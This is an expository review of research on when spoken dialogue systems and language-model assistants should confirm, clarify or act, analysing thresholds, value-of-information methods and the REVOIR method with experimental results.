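Higgins should be stricter about accepting "mailbox" than "two" only because it can also ask. If it could only accept or reject, the formula for p* from the voicemail problem would give a threshold of M / (M + R), which is 0.58 for "mailbox" and 0.71 for "two". The more informative word would then have the lower threshold, because wrongly rejecting it wastes so much.

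Implicit confirmation is hardly ever the best reply here because of the 82% failure rate, and where it is best, it saves less than one syllable over the next best reply. With RoomLine's failure rate of about 52%, it would be the best reply to "mailbox" from 0.66 to 0.94. But RoomLine's callers also answered explicit confirmations more reliably, saying some form of "yes" to 94% of the correct ones. Using that figure as well shrinks the range to 0.89 to 0.94. A designer therefore can't set these thresholds without knowing how people respond to the particular wording.

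RavenClaw's designers had to invent a score for the trouble that a confirmation saves later. Skantze measured that trouble, which is a clear improvement, but he had not yet tested the resulting policy against hand-set thresholds. His figures come from dialogues in which Higgins used hand-set thresholds. New thresholds would change the dialogues and therefore the figures, so he recommends repeating the estimate. The method considers one word at a time, and considering two uncertain words together would require 64 costs instead of 8. Measuring costs in syllables suits a task in which mistakes only waste time, but it would not capture the harm of buying the wrong ticket.

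### When the best threshold is zero

Bohus and Rudnicky (2002) had already used recorded calls to estimate the effects of accepting and rejecting what a system hears. In *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator*, they studied 134 calls to a Carnegie Mellon system for planning air travel. They scored each call by the number of correct pieces of information the system took in per turn, minus the number of wrong ones. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of decision changed the score, including false acceptances, where the system accepts something it misheard, and false rejections, where it discards something it heard correctly.

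| Decision | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| False acceptance, with information the system could use | −2.12 |
| False acceptance, with nothing it could use | −0.48 |
| False rejection | −1.33 |
| Correct rejection | −0.56 |

A false acceptance of usable information was 1.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. The regression explained 94% of the variation in the scores, but this is less impressive because the score itself subtracts wrong information that the system accepts.

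Bohus and Rudnicky calculated the total loss at different thresholds and found that it was almost the same anywhere between 0 and 0.5, even though these costs seem to call for a fairly strict threshold. Even accepting everything would have made no significant difference. They attribute this mainly to the design of the system, which misheard callers fairly rarely and let them replace a wrong value by saying the right one.

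*A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) extended the method to set separate thresholds for different types of question, and applied it to RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms. Bohus reports the details, using 449 calls by 46 people. RoomLine had rejected everything with a confidence score below 0.3. This time the regression predicted whether a call succeeded, and the table shows the change in the log odds of success for each additional item per turn.

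| Type of question | Effect of a correct item | Effect of a wrong item | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | +0.58 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Yes/no ("Do you want a reservation for this room?") | +3.39 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Other ("Starting at what time do you need the room?") | +2.53 | −3.56 | 0.61 |

So for two of the three types, RoomLine should never have rejected anything. Bohus also looked for the thresholds that minimized the length of successful calls and found the same ones.

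When the system has misheard, the caller has to say the value again whether the system rejected it or stored it. A false acceptance is therefore worse than a rejection only because replacing a stored value can take longer than repeating a rejected one. In the formula p* = C / (C + B), C is that extra time and B is the one turn the system wastes when it rejects a correct answer. If replacing a value takes a fifth of a turn longer than repeating it, the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.17. The threshold is zero if replacing the value takes no longer, and 0.75 if the mistake misdirects the conversation for three extra turns.

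After an open question, callers also tend to give several items at once, so a rejection discards more. One caller asked for a room for forty people with a network connection and a data projector. RoomLine extracted all three requirements correctly but rejected them because the confidence score was 0.14. Bohus estimates that with a threshold of zero, RoomLine would accept 0.35 more correct items and 0.15 more wrong ones per turn after open questions. Using the effects in the table, the correct items would raise the log odds by 0.20 and the wrong ones would lower them by 0.06. If a wrong item did as much harm here as it does after a question about the time, the wrong items would lower the log odds by 0.53, and accepting everything would be a mistake.

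Part of the result comes from a poor confidence score. Bohus had trained it on earlier calls, in which long utterances were often requests that RoomLine couldn't handle, so it gave long utterances low scores even when they were correct. RoomLine falsely rejected 17.4% of utterances after open questions and about 2% after other questions. The estimates of harm from wrong items after open and yes/no questions are also uncertain, since neither differs significantly from zero. For yes/no questions, any threshold up to about 0.6 would have done nearly as well, because the recogniser gave almost all those answers high scores. Bohus predicted that the new thresholds would raise task success from 83% to 87%, but noted that confirming this would require another experiment.

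A rejection threshold of zero means only that a doubtful answer to these questions is worth keeping, not that the system should act on every answer. RoomLine could still confirm a doubtful value, and it normally did so explicitly when the score was below 0.5 and implicitly when it was between 0.5 and 0.8.

Users can't always easily correct an error, even in a system that allows corrections. One caller to the air-travel system gave his name, and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether he meant the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece. He said "neither", and the system repeated the question. He gave in and said "Georgia". The system then began, "A flight from Athens... Where do you want to go?", and he asked to start over.

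### Correcting a wrong implicit confirmation

That last question was a wrong implicit confirmation. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) studied how people cope with such questions. It analysed 120 calls by 20 people to two Dutch train-timetable systems, one that mainly confirmed implicitly and one that always confirmed explicitly. A confirmation counted as wrong if it contained a misheard value or a wrong assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

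| Caller's reply | Explicit, correct | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, correct | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Silence | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Contains "no" or similar | 0% | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| Corrects a value | 0% | 73% | 0% | 92% |

People rarely said "no" to a wrong implicit confirmation. They mostly gave the right value in a longer sentence, often with unusual word order, which the system then had to recognise. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study by Levow in which the recogniser got 16% of utterances wrong after a correct recognition but 44% after an error. They suggest that people who notice a mistake start to over-articulate, which makes their speech harder to recognise.

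One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked on what day he wanted to travel to Winsum. He corrected the station and said eight o'clock, but didn't give a day. The system then asked on what day he wanted to travel to Utrecht at eight in the morning, so he had to correct both the station and the time of day. He named Reuver in every reply. Several turns later, the system had everything right except the station and asked him to confirm the whole trip. He said "no" and repeated "Reuver", and the system discarded everything and started over.

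Another caller said he wanted to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system asked what time he wanted to travel on July 12. When he said nothing, the system apologised for not understanding him and repeated the question with the same wrong date.

The 92% figure does not show that people catch nearly all wrong implicit confirmations, because the analysis by Krahmer and colleagues included only 29 of them and excluded replies in which callers accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. RoomLine's callers immediately corrected only 48% of wrong implicit confirmations. They corrected a smaller share, 138 of 457 (30%), when a wrong value merely happened to appear in a longer prompt.

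Callers sometimes had good reason not to correct RoomLine's errors. Of the 118 wrong values they let pass at first, 61 mattered for the booking, and callers later corrected 47 of those. They corrected only two of the 57 that didn't matter. Someone who needs a room on Friday from ten to eleven has no reason to object if the system wrongly adds a whiteboard, provided that a room is still available. They never corrected the other 14 errors that mattered, and these contributed directly to failed bookings.

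RoomLine treated silence as agreement. If it detected no objection after an implicit confirmation, it raised its confidence in the value to 0.95. In Bohus's counts, however, only 552 of the 670 values that callers did not object to were correct, or 82%. Before the callers replied, 71% of the implicitly confirmed values were correct, so the lack of an objection was some evidence that a value was correct, but much weaker evidence than RoomLine assumed. After an explicit confirmation, 98% of the values that callers did not object to were correct.

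*Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* found that people who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to recover than those whose input the system had rejected, and took longer when they did. The wording may not be the only cause, because after an implicit confirmation the system already has a wrong value on record, whereas after a rejection the value is only missing.

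Krahmer and colleagues propose that a system should begin with implicit confirmations and switch to explicit ones when the caller's replies show signs of trouble. Using features of the replies that they had labelled by hand, a program was 97% accurate at judging whether the confirmation had been wrong, compared with 68% for always guessing that it was correct. They report that a later version reached 90% using only information available to a running system.

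### What the Cambridge system asked

A learned policy can make this switch without a separate detector. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues describe a system at Cambridge University that recommends hotels, restaurants and bars in an invented town. Its policy can ask only for a missing detail, or ask for it while repeating something the user hasn't yet confirmed, as in "You want a restaurant. What kind of food would you like?" The policy can also confirm explicitly, ask the user to choose between two possibilities, or make a recommendation.

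The policy bases its choice on a short summary of the belief: the probabilities of the two most likely interpretations, the type of the user's last utterance, how detailed the leading interpretation is, and how much of it the user has confirmed. The system takes the action that proved best in training for the most similar summary. It can therefore ask different questions in two situations with the same leading probability, for instance if the user has confirmed the type of venue in only one of them.

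In a sample dialogue, the user wants an expensive restaurant with Russian food, but the recogniser makes several errors. Young and colleagues describe the beliefs in words, without giving the probabilities.

| Belief | What the system asks or does |
|---|---|
| Hotel is the most likely venue, but the user hasn't confirmed it | "You want a hotel? Whereabouts?" |
| Hotel still leads after the user has asked for a restaurant again | "Do you want a hotel?" |
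| Hotel and restaurant are about equally likely | "Do you want a hotel or a restaurant?" |
| The answer to that question was ambiguous | "You want a restaurant?" |
| Restaurant is confirmed, and Russian food has become more likely | "You want a restaurant serving Russian food?" |
| An expensive Russian restaurant is clearly the most likely goal | Recommends one |

The system confirmed implicitly only once, when one interpretation was clearly the most likely and there was no sign of trouble. After the user contradicted it, the policy moved to separate questions, as Krahmer and colleagues had recommended. The system also never had to discard the evidence it had collected, and evidence for Russian food kept adding up while it was still settling the type of venue. The 2013 review by Young and colleagues presents this as a general advantage of keeping a belief, because an objection lowers the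 probability of the leading interpretation, another takes its place, and the conversation continues.

The system's reward was 20 points for recommending a venue that matched everything the user wanted, minus 1 point for every system turn. The sample dialogue reached its recommendation on the seventh turn, earning 13 points before discounting. Skantze's unit would count the extra syllables in a question that repeats "restaurant", but this reward subtracts the same 1 point whether or not the word is repeated. Implicit confirmation therefore lowers the reward only if it leads to confusion.

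Because training took about 100,000 dialogues, Young and colleagues used a simulated user, and the policy's estimate of the likely confusion depended on how that user behaved. In the sample dialogue, the user immediately objects to the wrong hotel and names the right type of venue. About half of RoomLine's callers failed to do this after a wrong implicit confirmation. Young and colleagues varied the simulated user's patience but do not report how often it let an error pass. If it objected more often than real people do, the policy would have learned to confirm implicitly too often.

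## Language models that weigh each question against its cost

The Cambridge system needed about 100,000 simulated dialogues to learn when to ask. *Value of Information*, by Dong and colleagues, describes a method that needs no training. A program has a language model estimate what the user may want and how the user would answer various questions, then calculates whether the best question is worth its cost. Each turn has five steps:

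1. The model gives a probability for each possible user goal. This is the belief.
2. It writes a few closed questions, which are yes/no or multiple-choice questions.
3. It predicts the answer to each question under each possible goal. Weighted by the belief, these predictions give the probability of each answer.
4. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation, as if the user had given it, and the model states its belief again.
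5. The program finds the best question with the value-of-information formula and one-step lookahead. It asks that question if its value exceeds a fixed cost, and otherwise acts.

The questions have to be closed because an open question has too many possible answers to simulate. A planner for a telephone system could use the same formula, but most of the numbers in it now come from the language model.

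| What the calculation needs | POMDP for a telephone system | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | The designer lists them | The experimenters listed them for the guessing games |
| Starting belief | The designer sets it or estimates it from calls | The model states it |
| Possible questions | The designer lists them | The model writes them |
| Chance of each answer | A model of users and of the recogniser | The model predicts it |
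| Belief after an answer | Bayes' rule | The model states it again |
| Rewards and cost of asking | The designer sets them | The designer sets them |

After step 3, the program could use Bayes' rule to calculate the new belief. As the paper describes it, the program instead has the model estimate that belief from scratch, and nothing ensures that the estimate is consistent with the answers the model has just predicted.

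### Four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, with 1 point for a correct guess
- diagnosing which of 15 diseases a patient has, using real conversations between doctors and patients, with 10 points for a correct diagnosis
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing the user's choices in five earlier rounds
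- shopping in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from a request with details such as size and brand removed, with a score between 0 and 1 for the purchase

They compared it with four simpler methods. One never asks, and another asks a fixed number of questions. A third instructs the model to ask if it isn't confident enough to act. The last is a threshold rule, which asks until the model's stated confidence in its best answer reaches a fixed level.

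The paper combines the animal and diagnosis games into one score. The published figures are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect score without any questions would be 20. The table shows the results when each question deducts 0.05 points. It uses the best setting listed in the detailed results for both the fixed number of questions and the threshold.

| Method | Games, GPT-4.1 | Games, Gemini | Flights, GPT-4.1 | Flights, Gemini | Shopping, GPT-4.1 | Shopping, Gemini |
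|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instruction to ask if unsure | 2.89 | 3.79 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Best fixed number | 8.30 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Best threshold | 7.84 | 2.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Value of information | 9.07 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The method generally did best in the games and on flights with both models. It also avoids the trial and error needed to find the best fixed number of questions or the best threshold, both of which differ from setting to setting. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the paper compares the method's score of 14.14 in the games with 11.49 for the best threshold, but always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40.

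In the shop, GPT-4.1 asked slightly too many questions. Its 1.74 questions per purchase raised the purchase score by only 0.07, less than the 0.087 points deducted for asking them. On flights, it asked too few. When the program used a cost of 0.01 per question in its calculation, it asked 1.49 questions instead of 0.82 and chose better flights. With the true cost of 0.05 per question subtracted, it would still have scored 0.28 instead of 0.25.

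### One point for an animal, ten for a diagnosis

At a threshold of 90% confidence, the same 10% of doubt remains in the animal game and the diagnosis, but a question that removed it would be worth 0.1 points in the game and 1 point in the diagnosis.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with one game of each kind, at a cost of 0.05 points per question. In the animal game, the threshold rule kept asking until the 17th question. The value-of-information method stopped after the eighth, when stated confidence was only 55%, and correctly guessed an alpaca. In the diagnosis game, the threshold rule stopped after nine questions, when stated confidence in irritable bowel syndrome was 90%, but that diagnosis was wrong. The value-of-information method estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, 14 times its cost, so it asked four more and settled on constipation.

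The averages show the effect of stakes less directly, because the two games differ in more than their rewards. At a cost of 0.01, both models asked more questions about animals than about diseases, presumably because there are 100 animals and only 15 diseases. The change in each model's average when the cost rose to 0.05 is a better test. Gemini's questions about animals fell by about half, from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, while its questions about diseases fell only from 7.6 to 7.0, as the stakes would suggest. GPT-4.1's averages barely changed in either game, falling from 11.8 to 11.5 for animals and from 8.1 to 8.0 for diseases.

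### When questions become expensive

The paper also reports how Gemini did in the two games over a wider range of costs, against the best baseline at each cost.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
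| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The abstract highlights the lead of 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05. The detailed results for the same model and cost give the method 4.05 points instead of 5.01. In those results, the plain instruction to ask if unsure comes within 0.26 points of the method. The size of the lead is therefore uncertain.

At 0.10 the method did worse than a tuned threshold, and at 0.20 it did worse than it would have by never asking. One-step lookahead can't explain this. With correct probabilities, it stops asking too early, and it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the question's cost, so on average it could not do worse than never asking. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the loss may be due to chance. Any remaining loss must come from incorrect probability estimates.

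The loss most likely came from the animal games. Finding one animal among 100 takes nearly seven yes/no questions even if each one halves the options, and at 0.20 points per question the deductions would exceed the 1 point for a correct guess. But in the detailed results, Gemini got half of the diagnoses right after about seven questions, which would still leave an average of 3.6 points after the same deductions. The best policy was therefore to ask questions about the diseases and guess the animals without asking, and a method that accounts for stakes should have found it.

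Gemini was already asking too many questions about animals when the penalty was 0.05 points per question. It got 15% of the animals right after 4.2 questions and lost an average of 0.06 points per game, whereas guessing immediately would have earned 0.01. With correct probabilities, the program would not have asked even the first question. Gemini's immediate guess was right 1% of the time, and a yes/no question can at most double that, because the best guess after either answer was no more likely beforehand than the immediate guess. The question therefore adds at most 0.01 points, or 0.02 if "maybe" counts as a third answer, which is less than the 0.05-point penalty.

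The program's own estimates were much higher. In the alpaca game, after the first answer, it estimated that the next question was worth 0.26 points, when stated confidence in the best guess was 5%. If the program's confidence was similar, a yes/no question could have added at most about 0.05 points.

Such inflated estimates can also help. The early questions in this game are worth little individually but a lot as a series, so one-step lookahead undervalues them. GPT-4.1 asked them anyway, got 74% of the animals right at a cost of 0.05 and earned 0.17 points per game. The inflated estimates and the undervaluation happened to offset each other for GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini, and nothing in the method keeps the two errors in balance.

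### How accurate the beliefs are

Dong and colleagues checked whether the models were calibrated, meaning that guesses given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. The models were reasonably calibrated on animals and less so on diseases. However, the check covered only the most likely guess in the current belief. The value of a question depends on how much each possible answer would change the belief, which a model can estimate incorrectly even if its current guesses are calibrated.

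Suppose a shopper wants either a red or a blue shirt, each with probability 0.5, and the right one is worth 1 point. The program considers asking whether the shirt is a gift, which is unrelated to colour. Under Bayes' rule, each colour's probability stays at 0.5 whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing. But if the model gives red a probability of 0.6 after both a simulated "yes" and a simulated "no", the program values the question at 0.1 points and will ask it when asking deducts 0.05 points.

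There is some evidence that models do this. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four older open models a growing list of clues. In a version of 20 Questions, the models stated an average confidence of 78% to 91% but were right only 25% to 34% of the time. The researchers also added empty exchanges, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". In a game about cities, two of the models then rated their answers 12 and 15 percentage points more likely to be true. In 20 Questions, however, empty exchanges mostly lowered this probability.

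When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to state its confidence in 20 Questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 60 points. The gap fell to 13 points when they instead asked whether the clues were sufficient to leave only one possible answer. The threshold baseline in *Value of Information* relied on stated confidence, so it might have performed better with a better measure.

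Models may update their beliefs less accurately as a conversation gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates in strategic games followed Bayes' rule less closely as the games went on.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for customer-service agents with simulated customers. Their program had the model list up to five interpretations of what the customer needed, and asked a question if it expected the answer to raise the highest probability given to any of them by more than 0.27. They examined 3,445 of these decisions by three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. The median expected rise was 0.45, enough for one reply to take the best guess from a probability of 0.4 to 0.85, for example. The best question exceeded the threshold 82% of the time.

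Across all eight models in the study, this version did not reduce the burden of questions on users. Among the questions that passed, the estimated value had no correlation with the value assigned by a separate language model, whose judgments people agreed with in about 90% of comparisons. These results are strong evidence against the estimates in this adaptation, but they do not directly test the original method, because the adapted program measured the gain in certainty and ignored the value of a better action.

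*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with known probabilities to separate errors in a model's beliefs from errors in acting on them. With reasoning switched on, the leading models made no errors on the simplest problems. On the hardest ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost points mainly because their beliefs were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers gave it the probabilities. Having a program do the arithmetic avoids such errors in choosing an action, but the result still depends on the model's beliefs.

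Training can improve those beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Gemma 2 9B, with an ideal assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly, on a flight task much like the one above. Without extra training, the model recommended the same flight as the assistant about a third of the time, which is chance level for three flights. Agreement rose to 69% after training on the users' true choices, and to 84% after training on the assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. Unlike the true choices, the assistant's recommendations show what the evidence supports at each point.

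### The numbers someone has to supply

The abstract of *Value of Information* calls the method parameter-free, which is true in the sense that nobody has to search for a good threshold once the rewards and the cost of a question are known. But someone has to supply both, and they determine when the program stops asking. A cost of 0.05 means that 20 questions are as bad as missing an animal and 200 are as bad as missing a diagnosis. Multiplying every reward by ten without changing the cost would make each question count a tenth as much relative to the rewards.

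The experiments also give every wrong diagnosis a reward of zero, so mistaking appendicitis for constipation counts as no worse than the reverse. For a real patient, the first mistake could be fatal. To reflect this difference, a designer would need a separate value for each combination of true and diagnosed disease, as Williams and Young had for the voicemail system's four outcomes.

In the customer-service experiments, 82% of the best questions met a required gain of 0.27, 41% met 0.50 and 1.5% met 0.75. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues then enforced stricter settings on three models. The agents asked 1.73 questions per session at 0.50 and 0.44 at 0.65. At equal expected cost to the user, both settings earned less reward than simply limiting the number of questions. A badly chosen cost can therefore cause the same trouble as a badly chosen confidence threshold.

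In tests, researchers can calculate what an answer is worth instead of guessing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision into an optimisation problem, and a solver calculates how much the agent stands to lose by not knowing each missing fact. The calculation depends on the true conditions, which the experimenters know but an agent in use does not.

The formula also assumes that the agent will take the best action once it has the answer. *CLEAT* (2026) instead defines a question's value as how much better the current agent does with the answer than without it. Under this definition, asking for a shopper's size has no value if the agent then ignores the answer, even if a better agent would use it.

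### When people ask

People also choose between asking and acting when someone gives them an unclear request. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) found that they respond to both their uncertainty and the cost of acting, although the effect of cost was fairly small in one of the two experiments.

In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies in four short scenes. In one, a customer at a bar asks what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer would like. The researchers varied whether the full list had four or eight drinks and whether the bartender had a good idea of what the customer preferred.

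An unclear preference raised the odds of a clarifying question about fivefold when the list was long, but made no clear difference to how often people asked when it was short. With a short list, people who were uncertain listed everything more often instead, which is an easy way to be helpful without knowing what the customer wants.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is, on average, than the action one would choose with full information. It equals the value of a question that removes all uncertainty. Their model gives the probability of asking as

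P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (R − c)))

Here R is the expected regret, c is the level of regret at which asking and acting are equally likely, and τ sets how sharply people respond to regret. With a full list, the bartender wastes effort on extra words. With a partial list, the bartender may give the wrong one. R is the smaller of these two expected losses. The fitted averages, 3.6 for τ and 0.18 for c, give roughly these predictions.

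| Full list | Customer's preference | Expected regret | Predicted rate of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Unclear | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short | Unclear | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Fairly clear | 0.11 | 44% |

The actual rates of asking were within the model's margins of error. Versions of the model that left out either uncertainty or cost fitted the answers worse. The full model was worse at predicting what people did when they didn't ask, partly because people tended to pick the category the scene had mentioned last.

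The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does no harm, but in another scene a mistake means breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to take each action.

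The rating for a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when there was some uncertainty instead of none, but did not rise further when there was more. The rating for acting at once fell by 26 points with some uncertainty and by another 8 with more. Part of that fall may come from the scale, since people rated each cabinet separately and may have divided their ratings among the cabinets. When mistakes had worse consequences, the rating for a question rose by only 4.5 points and the rating for acting at once fell by 6.6.

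The situations were imagined and nobody lost anything by choosing badly, so the small effect of cost may not carry over to real mistakes. The experiments also varied only the cost of acting, so they can't show whether people ask less when the cost of asking rises, the condition in which the program with Gemini did worst. The researchers suggest that c could represent the cost of asking and be varied through time pressure or social context, for example when a question might make someone look incompetent to a superior.

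## An assistant that users can correct after it acts

In the guessing games of the last section, a wrong guess ended the game. Many assistants get another chance, because after they act, users can send a correction, a message explaining what was wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026 by Nguyen-Hien, Teh, Lee and Tan, presents a method called REVOIR that compares asking a question with acting now and learning from the correction. In the voicemail example, making mistakes easy to undo favoured acting because each mistake lost fewer points. A correction has the further benefit of showing the assistant what the user wanted.

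### A shared reward that only the user knows

REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. Because they share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, so a designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

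The best pair of policies is the solution to a very large POMDP. At each step, the planner has to choose an action for the robot and a rule that says what the person would do under every possible goal. With five goals, three actions for the person and four for the robot, there are 3⁵ × 4 = 972 options at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the robot's part of the solution is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this approach takes too much computation for practical problems. Most earlier experiments were correspondingly small. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe grid worlds with about ten possible rewards or fewer, where the goal might be to collect lemons.

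Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by fixing a model of the user in advance. In this model, the user makes a request, answers any questions, and then accepts or corrects what the assistant does. This leaves only the assistant's policy to choose, so the game becomes a POMDP like those for telephone systems. A language model simulates the user, replacing a designer's table of probabilities. Since goals and questions in ordinary language are too numerous for any POMDP solver, REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

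### Ask first or answer first

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant's belief is 0.6 for the original and 0.4 for the remake, and the right answer is worth 1 point. REVOIR compares two values, which in simplified form are:

V(ask) = expected value of acting after the reply − cost of the question and the reply

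V(act) = expected value of acting now + P(correction) · (value of acting again − cost of the correction)

If a question and its reply together take 0.1 points off the score, asking first scores 0.9. When the first answer is final, the correction term is zero and answering now scores only 0.6 on average, so the assistant should ask. If the user can send a correction that also takes off 0.1 points, answering now averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer. Answering scores higher here because only the 40% of users who meant the remake have to write a correction, while every user would have to reply to a question. Asking is the better choice only if a correction takes off more than 0.25 points.

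A question before the assistant acts can serve the same purpose as a correction afterward. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) reports a small user study in which users needed no corrections when a program clarified their request before passing it to a language model. One participant made five corrections without the program and went through three rounds of questions with it.

To estimate the two values, REVOIR has a language model list five interpretations of the request and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, are the belief. The model then writes five questions, simulates one reply to each question under each interpretation, and drafts and grades an answer for each resulting belief. The questions can be open, unlike those in Dong and colleagues' method, because REVOIR samples replies instead of listing every possible one.

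REVOIR roughly estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the leading interpretation, instead of simulating whether each user would correct the answer. If one interpretation scores 10 and the other four get the neutral score of 5, the leading one has a probability of only a third, so the estimated probability of a correction is two thirds. The formula also fails when one answer covers several interpretations. An answer that named both actors would leave the user nothing to correct, but its estimated value would be 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36 points when the maximum is 1. Answering is still the right choice in that case, but if an answer only partly satisfied each interpretation, the same error could make REVOIR skip a useful question.

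### Less uncertainty or a better answer

Many methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the assistant's belief. This can favour questions that don't help. Suppose someone asks when the pharmacy closes. The assistant estimates an 80% chance that they mean today and a 20% chance that they mean tomorrow, when it closes earlier. It also doesn't know which of four equally likely things they want to buy.

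| Question | Fall in entropy | Improvement in the chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you need to buy?" | 2 bits | 0 |
| "Do you mean today or tomorrow?" | 0.72 bits | 0.2 |

An assistant that maximises information gain asks about the shopping first. Even if it asked about the day first, it would still have 2 bits of uncertainty left and a reason to keep asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned REVOIR into such an assistant, which they call REIGN, by changing only the reward. The new reward is the logarithm of the probability that the belief assigns to the true goal. The expected reward is therefore the belief's negative entropy, −H(b), and a question is worth exactly the entropy it is expected to remove. They also tested a threshold rule that kept the same belief and asked questions until the belief's entropy was low enough.

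The test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one of those meanings in mind and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant and no corrections allowed, REIGN and the threshold rule gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked the user 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and the highest limits on message length, REIGN asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553.

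### Results with and without corrections

The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and this table gives them for the strictest length limits. The prompted model writes a line of reasoning before each decision to ask or answer, but does no calculations.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | | |
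| Prompted model | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |

When users could send corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, while the other methods in the table asked more. The prompted model asked more even though it had been told in its prompt that it could commit to an answer sooner because the user would correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that REVOIR also needed fewer questions and corrections in total. That is true at every looser limit, and at the loosest the total fell from 5.57 to 3.85, but at the limit in the table it rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

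The differences in score are small, and even a model that had seen the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. With corrections, REVOIR's answers were no better than the prompted model's, but users had to send fewer than half as many messages. With GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, REVOIR also gave the best answers when corrections were possible.

Whether its questions were worth asking depends on how much they burden the user. REVOIR applies no penalty to a message within the length limit, here 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, however many questions came before it. In the table, 1.94 questions raised the score by 0.042. With a deduction of more than about 0.022 points per question, answering directly would have scored better than REVOIR at any of the limits in the detailed results.

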